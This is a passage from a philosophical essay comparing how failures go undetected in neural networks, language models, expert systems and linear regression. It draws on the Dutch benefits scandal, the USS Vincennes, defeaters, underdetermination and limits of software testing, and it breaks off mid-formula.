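# Whether undetected failure is peculiar to AI or shared with expert systems and linear regression

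## What it means to be unable to detect a failure

Many decisions now start from a computer system's output, such as a score, a label, a forecast or a paragraph of text. A failure is an output that is wrong for the purpose someone uses it for, whether or not anyone notices. Detecting a failure means finding out that a particular output is wrong, or likely to be wrong, in time to avoid acting on it. People who work with artificial intelligence often cannot do this. People disagree about whether this difficulty is new or whether users of older tools, such as expert systems and linear regression, have always had it.

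Consider a recruiter who works with HireVue, a product that scores job applicants automatically from a recorded interview. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, describe the recruiter's position. She receives a suitability score for each candidate. She could in principle watch the recording and form her own view, but her workload leaves no time for it, so in practice she relies on the score. If the score is too low for a good candidate, she turns the candidate away and learns nothing more, because a firm does not see how the people it rejected would have done. (For some outputs no later event could settle the matter even in principle.)

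### Four kinds of system

Linear regression predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of input variables. To estimate the price of a flat, an analyst might enter its floor area, its age and its distance from the city centre. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to a constant to get a price. Software chooses the weights that bring the predictions closest to the recorded prices of past sales, usually by minimising the sum of the squared errors. Anyone with the equation can follow the calculation and repeat it by hand.

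An expert system draws conclusions by applying if-then rules that its builders wrote down from human experts. For example, it might take a patient's symptoms and laboratory results and produce a diagnosis. The program can print the chain of rules that led to its conclusion. A specialist can dispute a rule in that chain, but a user from outside the field may have no way to judge the rules, even though they can read them.

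A neural network consists of many weights, arranged in successive layers, that a training procedure fits to data. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an X-ray. Each layer multiplies, adds and applies a simple curve, then passes its results to the next, and the last layer produces a label or a quantity. Engineers can inspect every multiplication, but nobody can currently read the whole network as a set of reasons. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, give two causes: there are a vast number of weights, and the weights typically don't correspond to any quantity in the real world. This condition is usually called opacity, which means that a given person cannot know or follow the steps that led to an output. Opacity is relative to the person, so a regression equation is opaque to a clerk who never sees it.

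A language model is a neural network trained to continue text and used to answer questions and carry out tasks. It writes one fragment at a time, choosing each from the likely continuations of the text so far. The computations that produce each fragment are as hard to interpret as those in any other large network. A user can ask the model to explain its answer, but the explanation is generated the same way. The security technologist Bruce Schneier warns in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that language models can produce explanations that sound plausible but are ridiculous.

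### What "detecting failure" can mean

The phrase covers three sorts of knowledge, and a user can have one of them without the others.

A user may know that a particular output is wrong. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) covers knowledge at this level, with a framework for assessing whether a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output in context.

A user may know beforehand which kinds of input are risky. Buijsman and colleagues note that radiologists, for example, know an MRI scan will be inaccurate if the patient does not hold their breath throughout, so they pause the scan when they see the patient breathe.

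Or she may know the overall error rate, the share of outputs that turn out wrong over many cases.

Someone can know how often a system fails without being able to tell which of its outputs are wrong. Suppose a program sorts 1,000 benefit applications into "honest" and "suspicious", and careful testing has shown that it gets 90 percent of them right. The official who uses it should expect about 100 wrong labels, but nothing on her screen shows which ones they are. If she reversed 100 labels at random, she would correct about 10 and spoil about 90, leaving about 180 errors instead of 100. So if she has only the error rate to go on, she has reason to follow every label, including the wrong ones.

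Now suppose she learns that 80 of the 100 errors fall among the 200 applicants who moved house during the year. Labels are wrong for 40 percent of that group and 2.5 percent of everyone else. She now knows which files to check first, but she has not detected a failure until she opens one and finds evidence about that particular applicant.

The overall rate is still useful. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that publishing reliability scores lets people decide how far to rely on a system, and they cite experiments in which such scores helped. A score like this suits decisions about whether to adopt a tool, or how much weight to give it in general. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp reply in effect that a general sense of reliability offers little help later, when the user has to judge one candidate or one application. An overall rate also gives a near miss and an absurd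 error the same weight. Durán, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, discusses a similar objection by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, that egregious errors should affect our view of an algorithm's reliability however rare they are.

Being able to read a system's steps is different from being able to detect its failures. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp imagine an algorithm that flips a coin to choose between two answers. A user can understand it fully and still not know whether a particular answer is right, because she has no outside information to check it against. They argue that opacity makes failures harder to spot, but that removing it would not guarantee that anyone spots them. The readable rules of an expert system or the readable equation of a linear regression therefore do not by themselves enable a user to detect failures.

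### Dependence and defeaters

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call a user epistemically dependent on a system when she has difficulty verifying its outputs independently. Dependence comes in degrees. The recruiter could watch a few recordings, but some users have nothing to check the output against. A dependent user tends to base her decisions directly on the output, either because she trusts the system or because she has no alternative. If the output is wrong, she acts on a falsehood, and her dependence keeps her from noticing the error.

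They add that she may also break a norm of practical reasoning. A popular view in philosophy holds that a person should treat something as a reason for acting only if she knows it, and nobody can know what is false. A rival view requires only justified belief. This is the harder case for their argument, because a recruiter who follows a generally reliable score has done nothing improper by that standard, even when the score is wrong. They reply that the arrangement is meant to produce good decisions, so designers have a reason to prevent the mistake whether or not the user deserves blame.

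They propose supplying defeaters, which are pieces of information that remove or weaken the justification for relying on an output. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the output is false. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the source is unreliable in this case, which leaves open whether the output is true.

Both kinds of defeater were missing when the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. The crew had identified the plane as a "military aircraft", but that identification belonged to a stationary plane on a nearby Iranian base, because an operator had forgotten to reset the range of the identification system. The commercial flight log would have rebutted the identification, and a warning about the range setting would have undercut it. The ship carried the log, and a screen showed that the plane was climbing, not descending to attack.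 But the ship's sharp turns had scattered the papers, and the screen was far from the one that tracked the flight path, so this evidence was of no use because it did not reach the person deciding whether to fire.

Probability gives the distinction a more exact form, which Buijsman and Veluwenkamp take from the philosopher Kotzen. Let H be the claim that an output makes, E the fact that the system produced this output, and D the new information. D rebuts if it lowers the probability of H both on its own and in combination with E:

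p(H | D) < p(H) and p(H | E and D) < p(H | E).

D undercuts if it lowers the degree to which E confirms H. Kotzen's preferred measure of that degree is

log [ p(E | H) / p(E | not-H) ],

which compares how often the system gives this output when the claim is true with how often it does so when the claim is false.

Suppose that 5 percent of applicants commit fraud, and that a system flags 80 percent of the fraudsters and 10 percent of the honest applicants. The ratio of these two rates is 8, and a flagged applicant has roughly a 30 percent chance of being a fraudster. The official then learns that among applicants with two nationalities, who commit fraud no more often than others, the system still flags 80 percent of the fraudsters but also flags half of the honest applicants. For this group the ratio falls to 1.6 and the chance of fraud to about 8 percent. The flag is now much weaker evidence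 against an applicant with two nationalities, even though the official has learned nothing new about that applicant's conduct.

The paper's own case study is close to this example. In 2011 the Dutch tax agency decided to introduce a system for checking applications before it paid benefits, and in 2013 it added an algorithm that gave each application a risk score and labelled some as potentially fraudulent. An official then decided whether to investigate. According to Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, managers deliberately gave the official as little information as possible, so the screen showed only whether the application was suspicious. The official could open the full file after deciding to investigate, but by then staff often read it very critically, and small errors could lead to penalties. The algorithm wrongly labelled many people with dual nationality. In June 2019 the agency decided to stop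 using that information, and in July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found its use unlawful and discriminatory. The affair contributed to the cabinet's resignation in 2021.

To work out which defeaters the official should have had, the paper lists the ways an output can be wrong. The system may be less than fully accurate. It may suffer from distribution shift, meaning that the cases it now handles differ from those its builders used. It may lack a relevant variable, be biased, or rely on a correlation that reflects no causal relationship. The paper applies all but the last of these to the Dutch case.

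A list of the variables that most affected the score, with a measure of the score's uncertainty, could have cast doubt on a flag that rested on something irrelevant. The agency had built the system after criminals registered people at false Dutch addresses, so a record of several years' residence and tax payments at the stated address would have rebutted a suspicion of that fraud. Many people who worked with the system knew that the criminals had later changed their methods, but nobody updated the model. A message saying that the model was out of date would have cast doubt on its output. Applicants could also have sent in documents that the system had never considered.

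The authors also suggest re-running an application with only the nationality altered, to see whether the label changes, and they class the result as a rebutting defeater. By the definitions above it looks more like an undercutting one, since it discredits the label without showing that the applicant is honest. (*Autonomy by Design* muddies the vocabulary further: there "undermining" stands for doubt about reliability, and "undercutting" for evidence in favour of another conclusion.)

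Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that defeaters have drawbacks. Each one takes time to weigh, designers must set a threshold for showing it, and an official who receives only undercutting defeaters may be left with no answer. The benefits are also uncertain, and in 2025 Buijsman and colleagues still described empirical evidence for the proposal as wanting. An older experiment gives some reason for caution, because people in it ignored defeaters in plain view. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same error.

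### The objection and the reply

Nothing in this account of dependence is particular to AI. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp say that the technical part of the systems they have in mind need not be AI, and the *Vincennes* did not use a neural network. One could therefore object that the inability to detect failure is as much a problem with regression models and expert systems as with AI. A bank clerk cannot verify a credit score from a regression model, and a nurse cannot verify an expert system's conclusion in a specialty she does not know.

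The economist John Quiggin (2018) makes a related point about the sources of error. He notes that until recently people called predictive systems of this kind "models", and that statisticians have spent decades cataloguing how they go wrong. Peters (2024) observes more broadly in *Living with Uncertainty* that all inductive reasoning carries a risk of error, with or without a machine. Neither point quite establishes the objection, because two tools can share their sources of error and still differ in how visible the errors are.

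The reply is that AI fails unpredictably on standard inputs, whereas older systems fail mainly on outliers. If that is true, users of older systems can follow a rule of thumb that users of AI can't, which is to be more careful with outliers than with standard inputs.

A standard input is the kind of case that the builders designed the system to handle and that its user regards as routine. An outlier is a case that lies far, by some stated measure of distance, from the data or situations on which they based the system. If an analyst fits a regression model to flats of 40 to 150 square metres, a flat of 90 square metres is a standard input and a castle is an outlier. A case can be both. When a hospital replaces its scanner, the new images may look routine to the radiologist but lie far, pixel by pixel, from the training images. A failure on such an image would seem unpredictable to the radiologist,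 though an engineer with the right measure might have expected it.

Commentators on language models disagree about the facts on which the reply relies. Hackaday's *AI Mistakes Are Different and That's a Problem* (2025) reports Schneier's view that the models' mistakes seem random and are not confined to particular topics, though he compares the models with people, not with older software. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* that generative AI fails on cases far enough from its training examples, which is how the reply says the older systems fail.

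That leaves three answers to whether undetected failure is peculiar to AI. One is that the problem is shared, because users of any system whose outputs they cannot verify are in the same position. Another is that AI is different, because its failures fall on inputs that give the user no cause for suspicion. The third is that detection depends on whether someone has the time, independent information and authority to catch a failure, not on the type of system. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) gives this third answer some support. In the 695 documented incidents it covers, what people could know, see, stop and undo depended on how an organisation had deployed an AI agent, not on the underlying model. All of those incidents involved AI, so they cannot show whether a regression model in the same setting would have served its users better or worse.

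## The case that the problem is shared

Neither a bank clerk who reads a credit score from a regression model nor a recruiter who reads a suitability score from HireVue can check the score against the person it describes. This shared difficulty is the best starting point for arguing that undetected failure is a shared problem, because the argument then needs no claim about how often each kind of system goes wrong.

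1. To find out that an output is wrong, a user needs access to the truth that does not run through the system, such as a second measurement, a file or her own expertise.
2. A dependent user has no such access, or has no time to use it.
3. Whether she has it depends on her situation and on the question she is asking, not on what produced the output.
4. Her position is therefore the same whether the output came from a rule base, a regression or a neural network.

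Suppose the bank replaces its regression model with a neural network overnight but leaves the clerk's screen unchanged, so that she still sees a score of 612. She can check the score no better or worse than before.

But the replacement makes no difference to the clerk only because she sees nothing except the score. The first premise leaves out undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to distrust an output that don't reveal the correct answer. If a colleague tells her that the regression model's data contained no self-employed people, she has reason to distrust a self-employed applicant's score, even though she has learned nothing about whether he will repay. Whether anyone can give her such a warning may well depend on the type of system, so people who think the problem is shared need to show that these warnings are hard to get for older systems too.

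### What data leave open

Past cases never settle by themselves what the answer to a new case will be. Philosophers call this underdetermination: many different rules fit the same data and disagree about everything else. Take three flats of 50, 60 and 70 square metres that sold for 200,000, 240,000 and 280,000 euros. The straight line

price = 4,000 × area

fits them perfectly. So does

price = 4,000 × area + c × (area − 50) × (area − 60) × (area − 70)

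for any number c, because the added term is zero at each of the three recorded areas. With c = 100, a flat of 80 square metres costs 920,000 euros instead of 320,000, and a flat of 65 square metres costs 222,500 instead of 260,000. By choosing c, an analyst can get any price at all for a flat of any other size. A fourth sale would rule out most of these curves, but the analyst could then write a new family of curves with a fourth bracket.

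The flat of 65 square metres lies between two recorded flats, so it is not an outlier. But a regression can be badly wrong even in the middle of its range if the real relation dips where nobody has collected data, which weakens the claim that older systems fail mainly on outliers.

An analyst who prefers the straight line relies on a belief about how flats are priced, and that belief does not come from the three sales. In other cases, science sometimes supplies the belief. For example, a metal spring stretches in proportion to the force on it until it reaches its elastic limit, so an engineer can justify a straight line up to that limit and knows not to extend it further.

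Neural networks have the same problem. Training selects one function that fits the examples, but other functions would fit them equally well and label the next image differently. An expert system's rules come from people, but those people learned from a finite number of patients, or from theories that go beyond the evidence for them.

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, states that every learning method does equally well on cases outside its training data, averaged over all possible relations between inputs and outcomes. Suppose a form has three yes-or-no questions, which allow eight kinds of applicant, and an agency knows which of two labels is right for six of them. The other two kinds could have their labels in four different combinations. Whatever a method predicts, it gets both labels right in one combination, one right in two, and neither right in the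 last. It therefore averages one correct label out of two, the same as tossing a coin.

That average gives equal weight to every conceivable relation, and almost all of them have no pattern. The actual world has many patterns, and methods that assume gradual change often beat a coin flip easily, so regressions and neural networks can fail at different rates in practice. The theorem still implies that each succeeds only where its assumptions match the world, and the data it was fitted to can't guarantee that they match for new cases.

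Underdetermination affects both linear regression and neural networks, but people can state the assumption behind a regression. If the assumption is that a property's price rises in proportion to its area, an estate agent can dispute it and may be able to tell the regression's user when to doubt the result. A network that reads photographs of a million pixels, each in one of 256 shades, has 256 to the power of one million possible inputs, and nobody can state what assumptions its training has produced about the ones it wasn't trained on.

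### What testing leaves open

Builders of older systems cannot always rule out undetected failures by testing every case. An expert system that asks 30 yes-or-no questions can receive about 1.07 billion combinations of answers, and checking one per second without a break would take 34 years.

Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, make a similar argument about software in general. They count a program's paths, the different sequences of instructions it can follow from start to finish. Each if-then statement with two outcomes doubles the number of paths, and they estimate that real programs contain about one such statement per ten lines. A 1,000-line program would then have 2^100, or about 10^30, paths, and testing them all at one per second would take some 10^13 times the lifetime of the universe. Most scientific programs are far longer. Symons and Horner put the practical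 limit for testing every path at about 300 lines, or 2^30 paths. They give 2^30 as roughly 100 million, but it is over a billion, so on their own assumptions the limit should be nearer 270 lines.

Errors in scientific programs can be serious and go unnoticed. Symons and Horner cite a 1997 study in which Les Hatton examined about 15 such programs, each at least 50,000 lines long, and found that their results were accurate to at most one significant digit. A program can print six digits without indicating that only one is reliable.

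Faster testing would not make the idea practical. In *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (2019), the same two authors imagine an automatic tester limited only by the time light takes to travel one metre. It would still need around ten thousand lifetimes of the universe to test the 1,000-line program.

Symons and Horner conclude that nobody can, in general, characterise how errors are distributed in a program of any size. This goes too far if it means that nobody can estimate an error rate. An agency can draw 1,000 applications at random, investigate each one and count the wrong labels, without knowing anything about the program's paths. If it finds none, it can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate for applications of that kind is below 0.3 percent. Symons and Horner object to a related method, in which engineers run a program for a while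 and record its errors, because the program follows only a tiny share of its paths in that time. They are right that such figures don't show which combinations of answers produce the remaining errors.

Angius (2014), in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, accepts their main argument but denies that the difficulty is unique to software. He compares the impossibility of testing every path through a program to the problem of justifying a general law from a finite number of instances. If he is right, the limits of testing are a form of underdetermination, which also affects science done without computers.

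Linear regression fits this argument badly. Symons and Horner point out that Newton's theory of motion contains no if-then branches and so has a single path. The same is true of a regression equation. If it has 30 yes-or-no inputs, an auditor can work out the whole equation in 31 runs. One run with every answer set to "no" gives the constant. Each of the other 30 has a single "yes", and subtracting the constant from its result gives the weight for that input. She can then calculate the other outputs, about a billion of them, herself, though she needs data to check whether they are true. Expert systems generally allow no such shortcut, because a rule can make the effect of one answer depend on several others.

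However, the number of paths does not distinguish old systems from new ones. A neural network whose layers apply a smooth curve carries out the same operations on every input, so it also has only one path. It is hard to test because its inputs interact in complicated ways, and 31 runs would not reveal those interactions.

Engineers also have alternatives to testing. In model checking, a program searches a mathematical description of a system's possible states to check whether the system meets a specification. Symons and Horner report that engineers have verified hardware circuits with at least 10^50 states this way. Their proof shows that no method would work for all software, but verifying a particular rule base might still be possible.

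Model checking depends on having a correct specification. It could show that an expert system never recommends two drugs that its specification forbids together, but not that the specification forbids the right combinations. Nobody can write a specification for an image classifier that defines, pixel by pixel, what counts as a tumour. Expert-system builders can therefore rule out some failures in advance that classifier builders cannot.

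### Experts and instruments

People also depend on other people whose reasoning they cannot follow. A patient cannot check a specialist's diagnosis, and most scientists use instruments they could not build. If this dependence is acceptable, AI's opacity may seem to add no new problem.

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from a view that she finds widely accepted among philosophers who study scientific collaboration. No member of a large research team can check everything, so the members have to trust one another. This trust is more than the reliance a climber places on a rope, because a colleague, unlike a rope, can betray it by faking data and can answer for the work. On this view, a scientist may use an instrument she doesn't understand if somebody else understands it and takes responsibility for it. Its opacity to her is accidental,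 because she could learn what that person knows.

Koskinen argues that many AI applications are opaque in a stronger way. She uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's term "essential opacity" for a process that people, given human limits, could never fully understand. If even a system's developers can't fully understand it, the scientist has no one to trust who does, so she relies on it blindly.

Koskinen illustrates the danger with an experiment from 2018. Researchers designed a small printed patch that looks like a jumble of colours to people. When they placed it in a scene, image classifiers labelled the picture a toaster, whatever else was in it. Koskinen observes that a scientist would probably notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but might miss an equally serious error that looked less absurd.

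Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that her standard for responsibility is too demanding. In his view, a person can take responsibility for a system by designing, monitoring and controlling it so that it works reliably, without understanding every step inside it. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does, even though they do not understand the computations in the child's brain. Researchers do not fully know how they reach their own conclusions either. If responsibility required full understanding, nobody, including the researcher, could take responsibility for a researcher's work.

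Peters adds that scientific communities cope with opaque minds through outside controls such as validation, reproducibility and reporting guidelines, and that developers can apply similar controls to AI. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, likewise suspect a double standard, in which people demand more transparency from machines than human decision-makers can offer.

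Koskinen had anticipated the comparison with minds. She argues that how a scientist came to believe something does not matter, because the justification is separate from the mental process and other people can examine it. But a claim from an opaque application may have no separate justification, only an approximate reconstruction of what the system did. Peters answers that the reasons researchers give are often reconstructions too.

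This is the weakest part of his reply. A chemist may be mistaken about what led her to a conclusion, but her readers can still check the measurements she offers as evidence. Those measurements give them independent access to the truth, which the dependent user lacks. Koskinen and Peters both accept that opacity can be harmless when scientists take only a hypothesis from an AI system and test it by other means.

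Peters grants that researchers and AI still differ. He had argued in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2023) that human and AI decision-making are not equally opaque. One difference he mentions is that people can adjust their later conduct to fit the reasons they have given, which current explanation tools for AI cannot do. He thinks developers can make up for this by adjusting the system themselves.

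In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) offers AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts protein structure, as a counterexample to Koskinen. He argues that scientists can rely on it if trustworthy researchers have shown by experiment that it is reliable in the relevant context, even though nobody understands everything it learned in training. The philosopher Eamon Duede agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but he holds that the principles that justify this are new to philosophy. Žliobaitė (2025) also sees a break with older instruments. These used fixed measurement functions with a physical rationale, whereas an AI-based instrument learns its function from data, which challenges the usual assumptions about uncertainty.

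Much of this dispute concerns whether scientists may rely on an opaque tool at all. Even a good answer to that question can leave the problem of detecting failures unsolved, because an error rate does not identify which outputs are wrong. A patient has the same problem with a specialist who is right 95 percent of the time, so the comparison with experts holds on this point. This similarity gives less support to the comparison between AI and older software, because Peters lists linear regression among the transparent methods and recommends that scientists consider such methods before opaque ones.

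### Developers and auditors

The argument from the user's position concerns someone who sees only the output. Developers and auditors see more, and how much more depends on the system. Boge and his co-author Paul Grünke call a process opaque if not all the elements that matter are known, essentially opaque if a person cannot know them all, and fundamentally opaque if no one can. A regression model is opaque to the clerk only in the first sense, because an auditor with the equation could tell her what she is missing. If Koskinen is right about the most complex networks, no auditor could do this for their users.

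Suppose a benefits agency uses a regression model that adds 15 points to the risk score of anyone with two nationalities. An auditor can see from the weights that this applies to every such applicant, whatever else is in the file. If the agency uses a neural network, she can re-run applications with only the nationality changed. She might find that this adds 2 points to one score, 40 to another and nothing to a third. She still has to guess the effect on applications she hasn't tried.

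Readable weights do not expose every failure. If the agency removes nationality from the equation, postcode may act as a proxy for it, with a weight that looks harmless. An auditor also cannot tell from the weights alone whether the world has changed since someone fitted the equation. And a statistician may be unable to interpret a model with several hundred overlapping inputs, just as a specialist may understand each rule in a system of thousands but not how the rules work together. The auditor's advantage over the clerk therefore shrinks as older systems grow, and some small neural networks may be easier to audit than some large regressions.

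Even so, the advantage is enough to limit the third premise. A user's position includes the people who can warn her, and what they can tell her depends partly on what produced the output. Two users who see only a score have the same kind of problem, whatever system produced it. But the problem may be worse for one of them once an auditor has examined the systems, because she might learn only an overall error rate while the other learns which applicants to check first.

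Any warning in a readable model still has to reach the person using it. Such a model would have helped the Dutch benefits officials only if someone had read it and told them what it contained.

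## The case that AI fails differently

An analyst who has fitted a regression to data on flats of 40 to 150 square metres can warn its users in advance not to rely on it for anything larger or smaller. If a hospital asks for a similar warning about a neural network that looks for tumours in scans, the engineer can say which scanners and patients the training images came from. But she cannot say which features of an image the network responds to, so she cannot say which new images it will get wrong. People who think AI is different can argue from this that neural networks, unlike older systems, fail on inputs that nobody can identify beforehand. They can make this argument without claiming that AI is wrong more often.

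Some critics of neural networks expect them to fail where older systems do. Ted Lewis and Peter Denning wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2018 that a network is quite reliable on inputs from its training set but often does badly on others. David Parnas added there in 2019 that a network may fail unexpectedly on data radically different from its training set. Even if they are right, a user warned about unfamiliar inputs still has to recognise them, and images from a new scanner can look routine to a radiologist.

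Networks can also rely on *shortcuts*, features that have little to do with what they are meant to detect. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes a network that sorts scans into "cancer" and "non-cancer" using non-medical information that someone encoded in the image by mistake. If a cancer clinic's scanner printed a small mark in the corner of each image, for example, a network could score well in tests by detecting the mark, then miss a tumour in a routine scan from another hospital. The paper calls such errors peculiar to machine learning and hard to anticipate, because the features the system uses often match no human concept. A regression can also rely on an irrelevant input, such as a postcode, but an analyst has to list that input, so an auditor can find it.

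### Four sources of error

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, compares neural networks with traditional scientific models, such as the standard model of particle physics or the classification of stars. He traces errors in both to four sources:

- The measurements may be wrong, including the labels on training examples.
- The model may not describe the phenomenon faithfully.
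- Scientists may have replaced the model with an approximation that is easier to calculate.
- The fitted parameters may be off, because the data are few or noisy or because the software did not find the best values.

Scorzato finds no difference in kind between the two types of model here, except that approximation affects some scientific models but not networks, because a network is already in a form that a computer can run. This is a large concession to people who think the problem is shared. He does find differences of degree. Networks have far more parameters, which makes them flexible but gives the fitting procedure more to get wrong. Statisticians used to think it hopeless to fit so many, and Scorzato accepts that the success of networks has refuted them, but he denies that this success shows how reliable a particular prediction is.

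His reason depends on the difference between statistical and systematic errors. A statistical error has a known distribution, like the scatter of repeated weighings on a good scale, so a formula can estimate the error. All other errors are systematic. If a scale always reads two kilograms too high, weighing again will not reveal the error, and someone has to suspect the scale. Errors from a wrong model are always systematic, so estimating them requires an assumption about how the model might be wrong.

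Scorzato argues that none of the usual statistical methods avoids this. The success rate on test data is a guide to future cases only if they resemble past ones. Regression software calculates standard errors on the assumption that the equation has the right form. Bayesian methods assign a starting probability to each model in some class and update it as data arrive, but they can't justify the choice of class. With enough data the starting probabilities usually stop mattering, but the theorems that show this don't apply when a model has about as many parameters as data points, or more. Engineers can also train a second network to flag the first one's doubtful outputs, but the user then has to rely on both networks.

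Nearly all of this applies to older models too. Newton's laws passed every test for over two centuries before physicists found conditions in which they fail. Scorzato concludes that data alone never establish any model's reliability, and that people must also examine its assumptions. His objection to neural networks is that their assumptions are too long to examine.

### The length of a model's assumptions

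Scorzato calls his measure of this length *epistemic complexity*. It is the length of the shortest statement, in any language, that gives all the assumptions needed to derive a model's results and ties them to things people can measure.

The proviso blocks a trick. Someone could define a "p-cat" as any picture that a certain network labels a cat, and then describe the network in one line by saying that it labels p-cats as cats. But engineers can change the network's label by altering a picture too slightly for anyone to notice. One of two pictures that look identical would then be a p-cat and the other would not, so people cannot measure whether a picture is a p-cat by looking at it.

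Scorzato roughly estimates that a traditional model and the background science it relies on take 100 to 10,000 characters to state. A modern network typically has billions of parameters. He counts all of them, because researchers have found no simple rules for which details of a network's training affect its outputs.

This standard does not require anyone to follow every step of a calculation. No physicist could repeat by hand the millions of operations in a large simulation, but a physicist can examine the few equations that determine them all.

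Builders of traditional models use measurable features to define each model's domain, the range of cases it is meant for. A user can then check whether a new case falls inside the domain and withhold the prediction if it does not. Scorzato says that builders of neural networks almost never provide such a definition, because they don't know which features the network has learned. He grants that an overlooked feature can make a traditional model fail within its domain, but he thinks this is rare for the best ones.

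Logistic regression is closer to a bank's credit score than Scorzato's traditional models are. It adapts linear regression to yes-or-no outcomes by converting a weighted sum into a probability. Scorzato places it between traditional models and neural networks. Its features define it, fitting it leads to a single best set of weights, and its builders can state its domain in terms of the features. He also considers random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Like neural networks, they are sensitive to details of their training, but they use a limited set of well-defined features, so their domain is clear. He thinks their sensitivity is closer to that of established simulation methods than to that of neural networks.

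The credit score gets only part of the benefit, because an auditor can read what the regression assumes but may have little reason to believe it. Evidence from many other fields supports the equations of physics, whereas a bank usually has only its own past loans to support the weight it gives to an applicant's age. Those loans may not even determine a single best set of weights. If every past applicant paid a third of their income in rent, many pairs of weights for income and rent would fit the data equally well but give different scores to an applicant who pays half.

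### Tractable, intelligible, fathomable

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli asks how much of a system a trained person can grasp, and distinguishes three levels. A system is *tractable* if it consists of definite operations that a computer can carry out, which is true of every technical system. It is *intelligible* if a person can inspect it part by part. It is *fathomable* if that person can contemplate the whole model at once and work through a prediction in reasonable time.

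Simple linear regression is tractable, intelligible and fathomable. Regressions with many terms, long lists of rules and random forests are tractable and intelligible, but too big to be fathomable. The networks that classify images are tractable, but neither intelligible nor fathomable.

Linear models are easy to inspect because a person can study one weight at a time, as the auditor did who found the 15 points for two nationalities. A person can check an expert system's rules in much the same way. Zerilli thinks neural networks differ in kind from both. A long regression strains a reader's memory and attention, but in his view nobody can in practice disentangle the interactions in a deep network.

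He ties intelligibility to linearity, but linearity can't be the whole explanation. A rule that recommends a drug only if the patient has a fever and is not pregnant is not linear, because the effect of the fever depends on the pregnancy. Yet he counts long lists of such rules as intelligible. A student could also work through a neural network with two inputs and three internal units on paper. Size seems to matter at least as much as the type of system.

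Zerilli classes human beings as opaque, along with deep networks. If he is right, opacity alone does not make errors unpredictable, because people can often predict where a colleague will go wrong.

### Errors that people do not expect

Schneier and Nathan Sanders explain how people manage this with one another. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know, so one mistake in calculus suggests that the person will make others on related questions. They make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and they often say they don't know when a question is beyond them.

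Institutions have built their checks around the mistakes people tend to make. Casinos rotate their dealers because dealers make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments.

According to Schneier and Sanders, language models' errors seem to fall at random, so a model may be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to make a mistake in calculus. They add that these errors come without signs of ignorance, because the model sounds just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

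Spot checks are less useful when errors are scattered than when they are concentrated in one topic. Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions, 20 on each of 50 topics, and 20 answers are wrong. If all the errors are in one topic, someone who checks one answer per topic is certain to find one, and can then check the rest of that topic. If the errors are scattered at random, the same 50 checks have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none, and finding one doesn't help locate the others.

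Schneier and Sanders, writing in January 2025, give no measurements of how errors are spread across topics. They also concede that people show some of the same oddities. For example, rewording a question can change a model's answer, but it also changes people's answers in opinion polls. They suggest asking a model the same question many times in different words and combining the answers, which a human expert would lose patience with.

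Only half of the contrast Schneier and Sanders draw separates AI from older software. A linear regression also gives no warning when its output is unreliable. If it was fitted to the prices of flats, it will still return a price for a castle. But an analyst can often say where a regression's errors will cluster, and if Schneier and Sanders are right, nobody can do that for a language model.

*Trustworthy AI* makes a related argument about classification systems. In its example, an oncologist is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a medical AI is right in 990, and they disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. Going by the counts alone, the patient should follow the AI. The paper takes up Humphreys's objection that these counts leave out what kinds of errors are made. People can usually ignore this when they rely on a human expert, because they make the same kinds of errors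 as the expert.

The paper calls an error *strange* if it results from a change in the input that people don't notice or think irrelevant, and would strike them as radically wrong if they knew the truth. Strange errors arise because people and machines judge similarity differently. Someone who misidentifies an elephant might call it a hippopotamus, but a network's second choice might be something a person would never consider. In the paper's medical example, an obscure pattern in a scan leads an AI to diagnose meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour. Such errors can occur without an attacker, and researchers have collected unaltered photographs that cause them in image classifiers. The paper concludes that nobody can currently anticipate what strange errors will be like or how large they will be.

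The argument applies only to systems with many possible outputs. A system that labels benefit applications "honest" or "suspicious" can make disastrous mistakes, but neither label is stranger than the other. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the Dutch benefits affair.

The paper also considers a safeguard: using only models whose errors never exceed some agreed degree of strangeness. It doubts that anyone could verify this, because tests can show only that no stranger error has occurred yet. With a regression, part of the job needs no testing. Take a model that scores loan applicants as

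score = 570 + 40a − 25b + 10c,

where a, b and c are three facts about the applicant, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The score can never be below 545 or above 620. It may still be wrong for a given applicant, but the bank knows the limits in advance.

### Small changes in the input

The loan equation also shows how much the score can change when the inputs change slightly. If every input of a linear model moves by at most e, the output moves by at most

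e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

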